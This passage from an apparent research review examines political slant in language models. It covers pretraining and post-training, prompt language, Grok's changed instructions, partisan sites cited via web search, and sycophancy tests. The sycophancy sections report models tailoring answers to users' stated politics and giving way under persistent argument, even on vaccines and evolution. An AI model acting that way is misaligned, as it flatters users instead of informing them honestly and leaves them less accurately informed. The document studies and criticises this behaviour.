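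For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. Several models from OpenAI and Anthropic were given the first ten words of phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media and completed 3% to 10% of them, so their training data probably included the phrases. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time.

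A similar pattern appeared across 37 countries, each home to most of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from the others in many other ways.

Small languages may be the most exposed to a single institution's influence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. Their findings make it plausible that training text affects answers about American politics, but they don't suggest that any one publisher could have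 a comparable effect in English, which is common in training data and used in many countries.

### What post-training adds

People who suspect that one-sided framing comes from post-training usually cite *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, a 2023 study by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues. They gave nine models about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of different groups of Americans. Models that had only been pretrained answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback answered more like liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The researchers noted that these groups resembled the contractors who had rated answers for OpenAI.

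The resemblance suggests that raters pass their politics on to the model, but nobody in the study retrained the model with different raters. The contractors also followed OpenAI's instructions, which could have had the same effect with any raters.

OLMo 3's developers released versions from several stages of training, so its positions can be compared across stages. The version with only pretraining already took the same side as the later versions on each policy area. According to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, post-training mostly made those positions stronger. The example answers used in post-training contained a smaller share of political documents than the pretraining text, but they took a significantly stronger position on five of the eight policy areas. This evidence comes from one small model, and its early positions are hard to measure because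 versions without post-training answer questionnaires erratically.

Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit some of their values from the language models they are built from. Some of what post-training adds may therefore come from pretraining, which makes it harder to tell how much each stage contributes. A reward model can also acquire a political lean without any political ratings, as the Pythia models trained to prefer true statements did.

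There is less evidence about the effect of written character rules, such as Anthropic's rule that Claude shouldn't sound identifiably conservative or liberal. Claude scores high for even-handedness, but other parts of its training could also explain those scores. To measure the rule's effect, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without it.

Training that changes a model's answers to a questionnaire may not change its explanations. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), researchers trained models on opinion surveys so that their choices better matched the public's. Training on one topic improved the match on nearly all the others, but the researchers saw no discernible difference in free-form answers. They thought this made sense because the training covered only the letters of multiple-choice options. A developer who used such training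 to correct a model's score on the political compass could leave its essays unchanged.

### Fuller answers and narrower choices

Post-training also affects how many views an answer contains, though studies seem to disagree about whether it increases or reduces the number. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the answers of base models, which have only been through pretraining, with those of tuned models. A tuned model tended to gather into one long answer information that a base model would have spread over several attempts, which is an improvement for someone who asks only once.

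Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, found a loss when they compared the base and tuned versions of eight families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They asked each model for the best solution to climate change in one sentence. They worded the request in 64 ways, sampled 50 answers to each wording, and sorted the proposed solutions into 48 topics.

Tuned models converged on a shorter list of solutions. In the larger tuned models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those in the base models. Mentions of social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power became less common. One base model recommended "a social and environmental transformation at a societal level", while its tuned version recommended renewable energy and carbon capture. In a smaller test on poverty and homelessness, tuned models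 similarly mentioned universal basic income and retraining more often, and reform of landlords and pensions less often.

These shifts don't run consistently to the left or the right. Universal basic income has most of its support on the left, but so do alternatives to capitalism and tighter rules for landlords. Tuning seems to favour familiar and often technical proposals, and which proposals it favours can vary between developers. Four commercial models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, brought up nuclear power much more often than the tuned open models. Peter and colleagues didn't compare these models with their base versions, most of which aren't public, so the cause of that difference is unknown.

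The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Peter and colleagues looked at variety across many one-sentence answers, which leave little room for a second view. Lake and colleagues looked at what a longer answer contains. A tuned model could give every user much the same overview, one that includes several common views but omits rarer ones. That would fit the OvertonBench results, in which eight models' answers together missed almost a third of the viewpoints.

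In Peter and colleagues' test, asking a model to brainstorm before answering restored some of the lost variety, though alternative economic systems remained rare. A model trained specially on climate questions stayed closest to the base models.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also found a link between tuning and lost variety. In every pair of models it tested, the base model wrote more varied continuations of Reddit conversations than its tuned version.

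The loss of variety doesn't depend on human ratings. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could choose among options in given proportions. In OLMo 2, the error grew with each stage of post-training. It was also larger in the tuned version of a Mistral model whose developer describes using example answers but no learning from human ratings. Further training on code did not increase the error. Replacing the raters might therefore change which views a model favours without making its answers more varied.

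Tuned models' writing also varies less than people's. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how much of a sample of human writing had a close match in the output of five tuned models. For Harry Potter fan fiction, the models matched about 53% of the human passages on average at the more random of two settings, while a second human sample of the same size matched 89%. The models fell furthest behind on unusual passages, and each model added to the pool increased coverage by less. The study tested only creative tasks, and because it included no base models, it doesn't show whether tuning causes the lack of variety.

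### The language of the question and the country of the developer

Lim and Röttger studied how much a model's stance depends on the language of the prompt and how much on where the model was made. They wrote 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, asking for letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues. Half of the issues concerned China and half the United States. Two American and two Chinese models answered every prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the stance of each text.

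The table adds together the texts that were mostly or entirely against the issue in the prompt:

| Model | Made in | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 33.4% | 17.9% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | US | 39.7% | 32.6% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 34.1% | 14.8% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3 | China | 27.1% | 10.8% | 19.0% | 30.4% |

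On China issues, language mattered more. In English, DeepSeek was as critical as GPT-4o-mini, but in Chinese both were only about half as critical. The effect was especially large for Xi Jinping's approach to governance, the drive for technological self-reliance and the handling of Covid-19.

On US issues, the developer's country usually mattered more, for example in texts about American economic policy and influence in Latin America. Switching to Chinese made the two Chinese models much more critical on these issues but the two American models slightly less critical.

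Over all 60 issues, language had a somewhat larger effect than origin. The average difference in stance grades, where 0 means identical, was 0.066 for language and 0.056 for origin. But origin made a clear difference on some of the most sensitive China issues. American models were more critical than Chinese ones on the treatment of Uyghurs, control over Tibet and censorship of entertainment.

The percentages in the table are only a rough guide to which country a model favours, because a stance on an issue isn't always a stance on a country. For example, the US set includes the release of a Chinese report on American human rights, and a text that praises the report isn't praising the United States.

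The effect of language is real in the sense that the model stays the same and only the language of the prompt changes. The study can't show why the effect occurs, but the experiment with scripted Chinese news suggests a plausible mechanism. "Origin" is much less precise, because American and Chinese models differ in their training text, their post-training and the laws their developers must follow, so Lim and Röttger call their findings on origin descriptive.

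### Changing Grok's instructions

A company can also change a model's answers after training, through the instructions in its prompt. The best-documented case is Grok, which answers questions on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Its developer, xAI, said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company reversed the change and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

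In July 2025, after Elon Musk complained that Grok relied too much on the mainstream media, xAI added instructions telling it to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. Days later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness and later blamed a separate software update that had restored old instructions for about 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was replying to. Outsiders still can't tell how much each instruction contributed, because both were in place at about the same time.

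These episodes show that a sentence or two can quickly change the political slant of a model's answers, but controlling the result is harder. The New York Times put 41 political questions to versions of Grok that summer and reported in September 2025 that xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them, especially on government and the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third, most of them social questions. In the Washington Post's test a year later, Grok 4.3 still gave more left-only than right-only answers.

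The effect of an instruction depends on what the model has already learned. An instruction to be sceptical of the media doesn't specify which claims it covers, so a model can apply it differently from one subject to the next. Grok's later shift to the right, if there was one, may have come as much from new training as from new instructions. xAI publishes the prompts but not the training data, so outside researchers can measure only part of how xAI steers Grok.

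### Pages found by web search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so publishers can influence answers without waiting for the next round of training. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sources, asked seven chatbots election questions related to 12 partisan websites that look like local newspapers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the ranking of the other five is unreliable.

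NewsGuard wrote its prompts around those sites, so the 48.2% rate doesn't apply to ordinary election questions. It also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The missing labels are the more useful finding, since a reader who sees only a newspaper-like name has no reason to discount the source.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, though NewsGuard had chosen six of each. This gap could arise without any left-leaning bias in the chatbots, because the progressive networks published much more often.

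One person can do something similar. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a Washington Post test of the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. In the test, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

In a test by the broadcaster NPR, ChatGPT cited a network of sites promoting Democrats in 19 answers, about half the total. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) gives an example from Michigan. When asked which candidates for a seat in Congress cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the most detailed plan. Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*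 (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so developers can do something about this.

Search engines have the same weakness. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on an August 2026 test with NewsGuard, in which chatbots presented false claims less often than the first page of search results did. Chatbots and search engines mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates. Those rates can be high. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study of more than 3,100 questions in which four chatbots cited state-controlled sources in 35% of their answers on foreign policy.

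Reliable sources can be one-sided too. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study of fact-checking by models with web search. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources the models cited as generally credible, but the mix leaned left, and filtering out fake newspapers wouldn't change that.

All these audits counted citations, and a citation doesn't prove that the source changed the framing. ChatGPT might have put McCann first even without the Beacon, if his own website had the longest plan. To find out, a tester would have to remove the Beacon from the search results and ask again.

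### Separating the causes

Instructions and web search are the easiest causes to isolate. A developer can ask a model the same question many times with and without its system prompt, and with search on and off, and measure how the space given to each side changes. Outsiders can do most of this through an API if the company publishes its prompts. They would also have to keep the user's wording and stated politics constant, since both can change the answer.

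Separating the effects of pretraining and post-training requires training new models. One experiment would train small models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning writing on each topic, matched for quality and length. Researchers would then post-train some models from each group on typical example answers and the rest on a politically balanced set. If the lean appeared only in models pretrained on ordinary web text, whichever examples they received, pretraining would be the main cause. If it appeared only in models post-trained on typical answers, whichever text they were pretrained on, post-training would be the main cause. If it appeared only in models given both ordinary web text and typical answers, neither stage would be enough to cause it alone.

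The experiment would need several training runs of each kind, because chance affects training. It would also need a comparison in which the researchers changed only non-political text, since *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that further training can shift a model's score regardless of the text's politics. The researchers should test explanations instead of multiple-choice answers, and ask each question in both directions. The results might not hold for models hundreds of times larger, but the experiment would be the first to compare the two stages directly on the kind of answer people read.

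The influence of raters is easier to study. Researchers could have two panels with different politics rate the same answers under the same instructions, then train a copy of the same model on each panel's ratings. Repeating this with different instructions would show whether a lean came from the raters or their instructions. Researchers can't randomly assign a model's country of origin, but they could give open American and Chinese base models the same post-training and see how much of the difference between them remained.

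## How the question and the questioner change the answer

The user's own message can also make an answer one-sided. Researchers disagree about how much of the slant in models' answers is latent bias, which appears even when nothing in the prompt asks for it, and how much is sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user appears to believe. Latent bias slants answers the same way for people of every party, while sycophancy gives a conservative and a progressive different accounts of the same issue, each closer to what that person already thought.

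The usual explanation for sycophancy is post-training. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a reward model can learn to favour agreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites a more exact version of this explanation, by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia. Suppose a user says that executions deter murder. If replies that endorse the claim receive a higher average reward than the model's other possible replies, post-training will make endorsement more common.

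Pretraining could have a similar effect without any raters. People who write "illegal immigrants" probably favour stricter immigration rules more often than people who write "undocumented migrants", so a model may learn to associate each phrase with a set of arguments.

### Loaded terms and loaded premises

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built a test called POLI-SHIFT to measure how much such signals change an answer. They asked ten models questions in English. Seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three were closed (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). The questions covered ten topics, such as immigration, abortion and the war in Ukraine, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, though some topics applied to only one or two of these countries.

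The researchers took neutrally worded questions from national election surveys as a baseline and compared them with three treatments:

- *Contested terms*: two versions of one question, each in the vocabulary of one side.
- *Loaded premises*: questions or statements that contain an assumption favouring one side.
- *User biography*: a neutral survey question after a short description of the user's politics, race, gender, age and education.

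A matched pair might put the same question in different contested terms, such as "Should undocumented migrants be able to apply for citizenship?" and "Should illegal immigrants be able to apply for citizenship?" In one of the actual pairs, about British military aid, the first version referred to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation".

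For the first two treatments, the models either chose a point on a five-point scale of agreement or wrote up to 50 words, which three judge models placed on a similar scale. The table shows how far apart the answers to the two sides' versions were, averaged over the ten models:

| Treatment | Multiple choice | Written answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested terms | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Loaded premises | 0.73 | 1.55 | 1.14 |

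Every model's answers shifted in the expected direction in both formats. The shift from contested terms was smaller in the closed models' written answers, at 0.25 to 0.36 points, and these results are the closest to what people see when they use a current assistant. Topic mattered more than country. The effect of contested terms was weakest on immigration, the topic with the best-known pair of terms, at 0.28 points, compared with more than a point on Gaza and gun control.

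Changing the terms sometimes reversed the side a model supported, in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Reversals were more common in multiple choice (24.0% and 7.3%) than in written answers (9.8% and 1.2%). GPT-6 Luna accounted for nearly all of the closed models' multiple-choice reversals, with a rate of 20.9%. The rate for written answers is uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% for the open-weight models, depending on which judge graded them. Some reversals may also be chance, since a model occasionally contradicts itself when asked the same question twice.

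The premise results look stronger, but they don't isolate the effect of wording. One multiple-choice item stated that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and an opposing item stated that immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from Americans. These are different claims, and someone could consistently accept both. The scoring would still record a shift, because it counts agreement with the first as support for immigration and agreement with the second as opposition. The open-weight models agreed on average with both sets of statements in about a fifth of the topic-country combinations, and these cases accounted for 38% of the measured gap.

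The written version asked *how* immigrants contribute more in taxes, or *how* immigration depresses wages. A model had to explain one side's claim to answer the question, so some of the 1.55 points comes from following the request. Premises had the larger effect only in this format. A model should still say when a premise is doubtful, but failing to challenge a premise isn't the same as changing position on immigration policy.

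Even contested terms are not perfectly equivalent. Calling the war "unprovoked", for example, is a claim about how it began. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the treatment as a test of politically loaded wording that holds the underlying policy question constant.

### What the model knows about the user

Stating a political ideology had a large effect in the biography treatment. The gap between answers to self-described liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education made little difference. The results cover eight models. One model wasn't tested with this treatment, and Gemini was left out because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts. Gemini failed to answer conservative users more often than liberal ones, so a user's politics can also affect whether they get an answer.

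A user can signal their politics by giving an opinion, naming a political group, or both. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* tested these signals separately and together in 13 models by asking for comments on short news items about 450 policy dilemmas. Some models shifted more in response to opinions, and others in response to labels. When a user supplied both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the separate effects. A developer who tests only whether a model gives in to a user's arguments could therefore miss its reaction to a label such as "conservative".

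Most people don't state their politics when they ask a question, but an assistant with a memory may have picked up hints from earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project studied 160 ChatGPT accounts and found that answers moved slightly towards the user's party when memory was on. To separate this effect from chance, the project asked every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The difference between the two answers without memory showed how much ChatGPT's answers vary anyway.

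The shift was small, at 0.10 standard deviations. The two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, weren't told which answers ChatGPT had personalised. ChatGPT almost never recommended a vote, and the researchers saw no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the slant probably came from emphasis.

These results are preliminary, and the average could mask larger shifts for people who often discuss politics with ChatGPT. The comparison also can't detect personalisation that remains when memory is off, such as any effect of the user's name or approximate location. Still, the study is a useful check on the laboratory results. Real accounts produced a much weaker signal than a prompt containing "I am a conservative", and the answers changed much less.

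### Fewer opposing views

An answer can favour the user's side without ever endorsing it, by leaving out what the other side would say. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, measured this with about 1,200 Reddit threads on politics, economics and personal conflicts. Their method, PluralEval, works in three steps:

1. It splits the comments in a thread into single opinions.
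2. It groups similar opinions into distinct viewpoints.
3. A language model checks how many of those viewpoints the tested model's answers cover.

When the prompt revealed the user's belief, models covered fewer views, and the ones they left out were mainly those that opposed that belief. Revealing a belief also made models worse at judging which views were popular. In one check on the threads about personal conflicts, GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the more popular of two opinions fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a belief.

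The published reviews and replies identify some limits of the test. The judge agreed with human raters on 80 of 100 sampled matches, and its errors were mostly in counting related opinions as the same. The test also pooled several answers to each question, so someone who read only one would probably see fewer views than the scores suggest. Reddit users aren't typical of the public, though this matters less when comparing the same questions with and without a stated belief.

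*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* explains why a model's answers, taken together, can hide this problem. For example, a model might give opponents of the death penalty the case for abolition and supporters the case for keeping it. Its answers overall could match public opinion closely enough to count as distributional pluralism, but each person would see only the side they already held. The paper argues that pluralism survives only if disagreement remains visible in the answer an individual user receives.

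### Longer conversations

All these tests used single questions, but people often continue a conversation and press for a clearer answer. *PoliticsBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as minimum wages and surveillance cameras. Each scenario had four stages. In the third, the model faced a deadline and had to say what was non-negotiable. Judge models scored how firmly each response took a stance, from 0 (no stance) to 5 (a strong stance with a commitment to act).

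Commitment averaged 3.08 when the models answered a direct political question and 4.47 across the role-play, with a peak of 4.75 in the third stage. The political direction of the answers barely changed, moving by an average of 0.61 points on a 200-point scale between the first and last stages. Much of the rise in commitment is unsurprising, because the scenarios required the models to choose between values, and a character in a story may take positions that an assistant wouldn't. The role-play also differed from the direct question in both task and length, so the comparison can't show that ordinary conversations make models more committed.

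The direction of a model's answer can change when the user consistently argues for one side. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including abortion, the death penalty and vaccine safety. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, played a user who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. The user kept asking for the model's opinion in one set of five-turn conversations, and in the other never asked but argued more and more forcefully.

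A judge classified the model's last reply. The researchers counted a model as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the user who supported the claim and the user who opposed it. The median model was sycophantic on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and 79% when the user argued. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 21% to 87%. Several models took a consistent position on the death penalty when asked directly, but sided with whichever user was arguing. Some even gave way on vaccines, climate change and evolution, where doing so makes the answer less accurate as well as less balanced.

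Conceding a good argument isn't always sycophancy, and each simulated user presented only one side. But the models could have raised the opposing arguments, which are in their training text. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better than the others, with sycophancy on 24% and 8% of topics when the user argued. Most real users are less persistent than a model instructed to keep up the pressure for five turns, so the 79% better describes behavior under sustained pressure than in everyday use.

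### Asking in both directions

To separate a model's own lean from agreement with the user, researchers can ask about the same claim twice, once as a supporter and once as an opponent. Suppose a judge scores each answer from −1 (entirely against the claim) to +1 (entirely for it). One simple way to split the result is

$$\text{lean}=\frac{S_{\text{for}}+S_{\text{against}}}{2},\qquad \text{deference}=\frac{S_{\text{for}}-S_{\text{against}}}{2}$$

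where *S* is the score of the answer to each user. If a supporter of abolishing capital punishment gets an answer that scores 0.8 and an opponent gets one that scores −0.2, the lean is 0.3 towards abolition and the deference is 0.5. If both get 0.3, the lean is the same but there is no deference. A test with only the supporter would have reported 0.8 and couldn't have shown how much of it came from the user.

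Reversing the claim also shows whether a model tends to agree regardless of what the claim says. The Political Compass Test is poorly designed to control for this tendency. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements on which agreement is right-wing and 20 on which it is left-wing, so a model that agreed with everything would score to the right. Since models score to the left, the imbalance can't explain their lean.

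Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, applied the idea to questions with correct answers in law, medicine and finance. For example, they asked nine open models whether a person's story raised a "courts" question, then asked, "This is not a courts question, correct?" A model that answered yes both times was wrong once. Models could do well on average and still almost never answer every version of a question correctly. None of these users had expressed an opinion, so a question's form can lead a model to a wrong answer even when it has no user opinion to agree with.

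*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a similar test for personal advice. The test describes the same conflict from each party's viewpoint and counts how often a model clears both narrators of blame, a sign of sycophancy, and how often it blames both, a sign of excessive criticism. Because the test counts both, a model can't do well by always contradicting the user.

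Törnberg and Schimmel's results look different when answers to users from both parties are compared. On the most partisan questions, 85–93% of answers to a progressive Democrat were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. For a conservative Republican, the share was 14–15% in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and at most 43% in the other models. The midpoint between the two users is therefore about 50% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which suggests almost no lean beyond deference to the user. For the model with the 43% share, the midpoint is about 66%.

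But most people don't see the midpoint, because they don't say which party they support. Törnberg and Schimmel suggested that models lean left in tests partly because they infer that an academic is asking. To explore this, they also had the asker claim to be a student, an "ordinary American" or a retiree on 30 of the questions. Claiming to be a student made almost no difference. The other two claims moved the answers slightly to the right, about 7% as far as claiming to be a conservative Republican did. If the lean were mainly a response to an imagined academic, claiming to be a retiree should have removed much more of it.

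The evidence is consistent with models having a default lean that a strong political signal can override. Törnberg and Schimmel object to the idea of a fixed ideology partly because models that leaned further left by default tended to move further right for the conservative user, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak support because they tested only six models, and a model that starts further left has to move further to reach the same position. It is unclear whether models defer more to one side. In their study, the rightward shift was about eight times as large as the leftward one. But in POLI-SHIFT, wording from the side liberals tended to favour moved answers further from the baseline than wording from the other side did, though the baseline used different questions.

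### When to adapt to the user

Some adaptation to the user is helpful, and it is the purpose of what Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism. A user who asks for a Catholic or libertarian view of the death penalty should get one, and a speechwriter may want arguments for only one side. A farmer who asks about a carbon tax will probably learn more from an answer about fuel and fertiliser than from a general overview.

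Adaptation becomes a problem when a model treats a passing remark as a request for one side. Suppose someone writes, "My brother was murdered and I want his killer executed. Should we abolish capital punishment?" A good answer might acknowledge the loss and discuss what executions do and don't offer victims' families. It should still mention wrongful convictions and the poor evidence on deterrence. If the model left these out to be kind, the grieving person would learn less than a stranger who asked only the question.

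OpenAI's rule that only an explicit instruction can override a model's default objectivity is roughly right. Under such a rule, a model could repeat a user's term "illegal immigrants" or switch to a neutral one, but the term wouldn't determine which arguments it gave. When a question assumes that immigration lowers wages, the model could explain why that might happen and then say how strong the evidence is. Developers could test this by asking each question with and without the remark, term or premise and checking whether any arguments disappear.

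Contradicting users also makes the answer depend on their politics, though it may expose them to views they wouldn't otherwise hear. When the simulated users argued, Claude Haiku 4.5 opposed both the supporter and the opponent of the same claim on 21% of topics. A better aim is to give everyone the same main arguments and the same assessment of how strong the evidence is, while adapting the examples and tone to the person.

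## Do readers notice a slant?

A slant does less harm if readers notice it, because they can discount the answer or look for the other side. Whether readers notice a slant also affects which models they trust and keep using, so companies have a commercial reason to measure how often they do.

### Ten thousand readers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on topics including the death penalty, tariffs, gun control and school vouchers. They then collected 180,126 judgements of the answers from 10,007 people in the United States. Readers compared answers head to head without knowing which models had written them, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Their opinions of Elon Musk or OpenAI therefore couldn't directly affect the ratings.

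For each pair, readers said whether one answer was more biased, both were, or neither was, and then which way the bias went, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The researchers averaged these judgements into a slant score for each model, with negative numbers for a lean towards Democrats. The simplest score of this kind is

$$\text{slant}=\frac{R-D}{N}$$

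where *D* is the number of judgements that an answer favoured Democrats, *R* is the number that it favoured Republicans, and *N* is the total, including judgements that it favoured neither. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. Under this formula, that could mean that out of 100 judgements, 27 found a Democratic slant, 10 a Republican one and 63 none. It could also mean that 17 found a Democratic slant and the other 83 found none. The score gives the direction of readers' overall verdict, but it doesn't show how many of them noticed a slant.

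Readers thought o3 leaned towards Democrats on 27 topics and towards neither party on the other three. They thought an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored −0.02, leaned towards Democrats on six topics, Republicans on three and neither on 21.

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Readers from both parties saw them this way, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in the models of seven. Readers saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's, which they saw as the least. They saw the models of Musk's xAI as the second most slanted, although the company promotes them as unbiased. Averaged over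 all readers, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so the counts by party probably include some very small slants.

Readers saw an answer on the death penalty from one of Alibaba's Qwen models as left-leaning. It argued for abolition on the grounds that executions give people no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Free Systems reports that readers rated a Gemini answer to the same question as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning. Readers could evidently recognise a slant in either direction, at least when they saw another answer beside it.

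### Telling the models to be neutral

The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The answers then contained more ambivalent words, such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". Readers perceived less slant in these answers and rated their quality higher, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

The instruction changed both the tone and the content of the answers, so the comparison can't show whether readers were rewarding the tone or the content. One neutral answer from a Google model presented strong arguments for and against the death penalty, which is an improvement on Qwen's answer. But a developer could also add "this is a complex issue" to a one-sided answer without changing its arguments. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding only the cautious phrases to some answers and only the missing arguments to others.

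The gain in interest was among Republicans, probably because the default answers were already closer to what Democrats wanted. Similarly, Stray and colleagues found that switching from GPT-5.4's default answers to balanced ones raised approval only among conservatives.

### Ratings of newer models

The models in the original study are now old, but Hall has described a later round of ratings of major models released by late summer 2025. Readers again saw all of them except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, but this time Grok seemed the most slanted. Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models.

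Stray and colleagues' study, published in May 2026, covers newer models but measures approval instead of slant. The two are closely related, since participants' answers to questions about approval, bias and fairness were strongly correlated. Approval of the models' default answers, averaged over 20 issues on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

| Model | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
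|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Four of the five models still pleased liberals more. Grok pleased both sides almost equally, but neither side very much. On 19 of the 20 issues, another answer in the study pleased one side more than Grok's did and the other side at least as much.

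Grok went from the most slanted model to the most evenly rated one, possibly because of changes at xAI, the different measure, or both. None of these ratings covers GPT-6.1 Sol or Grok 4.7, the models that chose opposing parties' candidates before the 2026 midterms.

### Hostile readers and friendly slants

Readers' judgements of slant depend on their own politics as well as on the text. People with strong views tend to see fair coverage as biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in 1985 with news coverage that non-partisans considered neutral. Partisans on each side thought the coverage favoured the other side.

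This effect could explain why Republicans saw more left-leaning slant than Democrats did. But it should have made Democrats suspect a lean to the right, and they also saw a lean to the left. Democrats' agreement with Republicans is the best evidence in the study that readers were responding to something in the answers. The true size of the slant is harder to determine, because Republicans may have exaggerated it and Democrats may have missed some of it.

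Stray and colleagues' results suggest that readers easily miss a slant in their own favour. Participants rated one answer per issue and had no other answer to compare it with. They were about as likely to agree that "This AI response is fair" when the answer argued only for their own side as when it was balanced. The average difference was at most 2%, in favour of the one-sided answer. Answers written for the opposing side got much lower approval.

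Stray and colleagues found that people approved somewhat more of answers from their own side than of balanced ones. This seems to conflict with a finding that Hall emphasises, that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than answers slanted towards their own party. A likely reason for the difference is that Stray and colleagues decided in advance which answers would be one-sided, whereas Hall's team relied on readers to identify the slanted ones. A reader who agrees with an answer may call it both good and neutral, so "unslanted" answers would get high marks even if some weren't balanced.

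Readers also can't tell that an answer leaves out an argument unless they already know the argument. Comparing two answers helps because one may include what the other omits, but people who use a chatbot normally see only one, so the original study may overestimate how often they notice a slant. One of Stray and colleagues' participants read a Gemini answer on the minimum wage and commented, "I didn't think of it that way before. It can hurt people as well." This reader probably wouldn't have noticed if the answer had omitted that point.

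Including more views doesn't guarantee that an answer will seem fairer. In the small comparison by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted.

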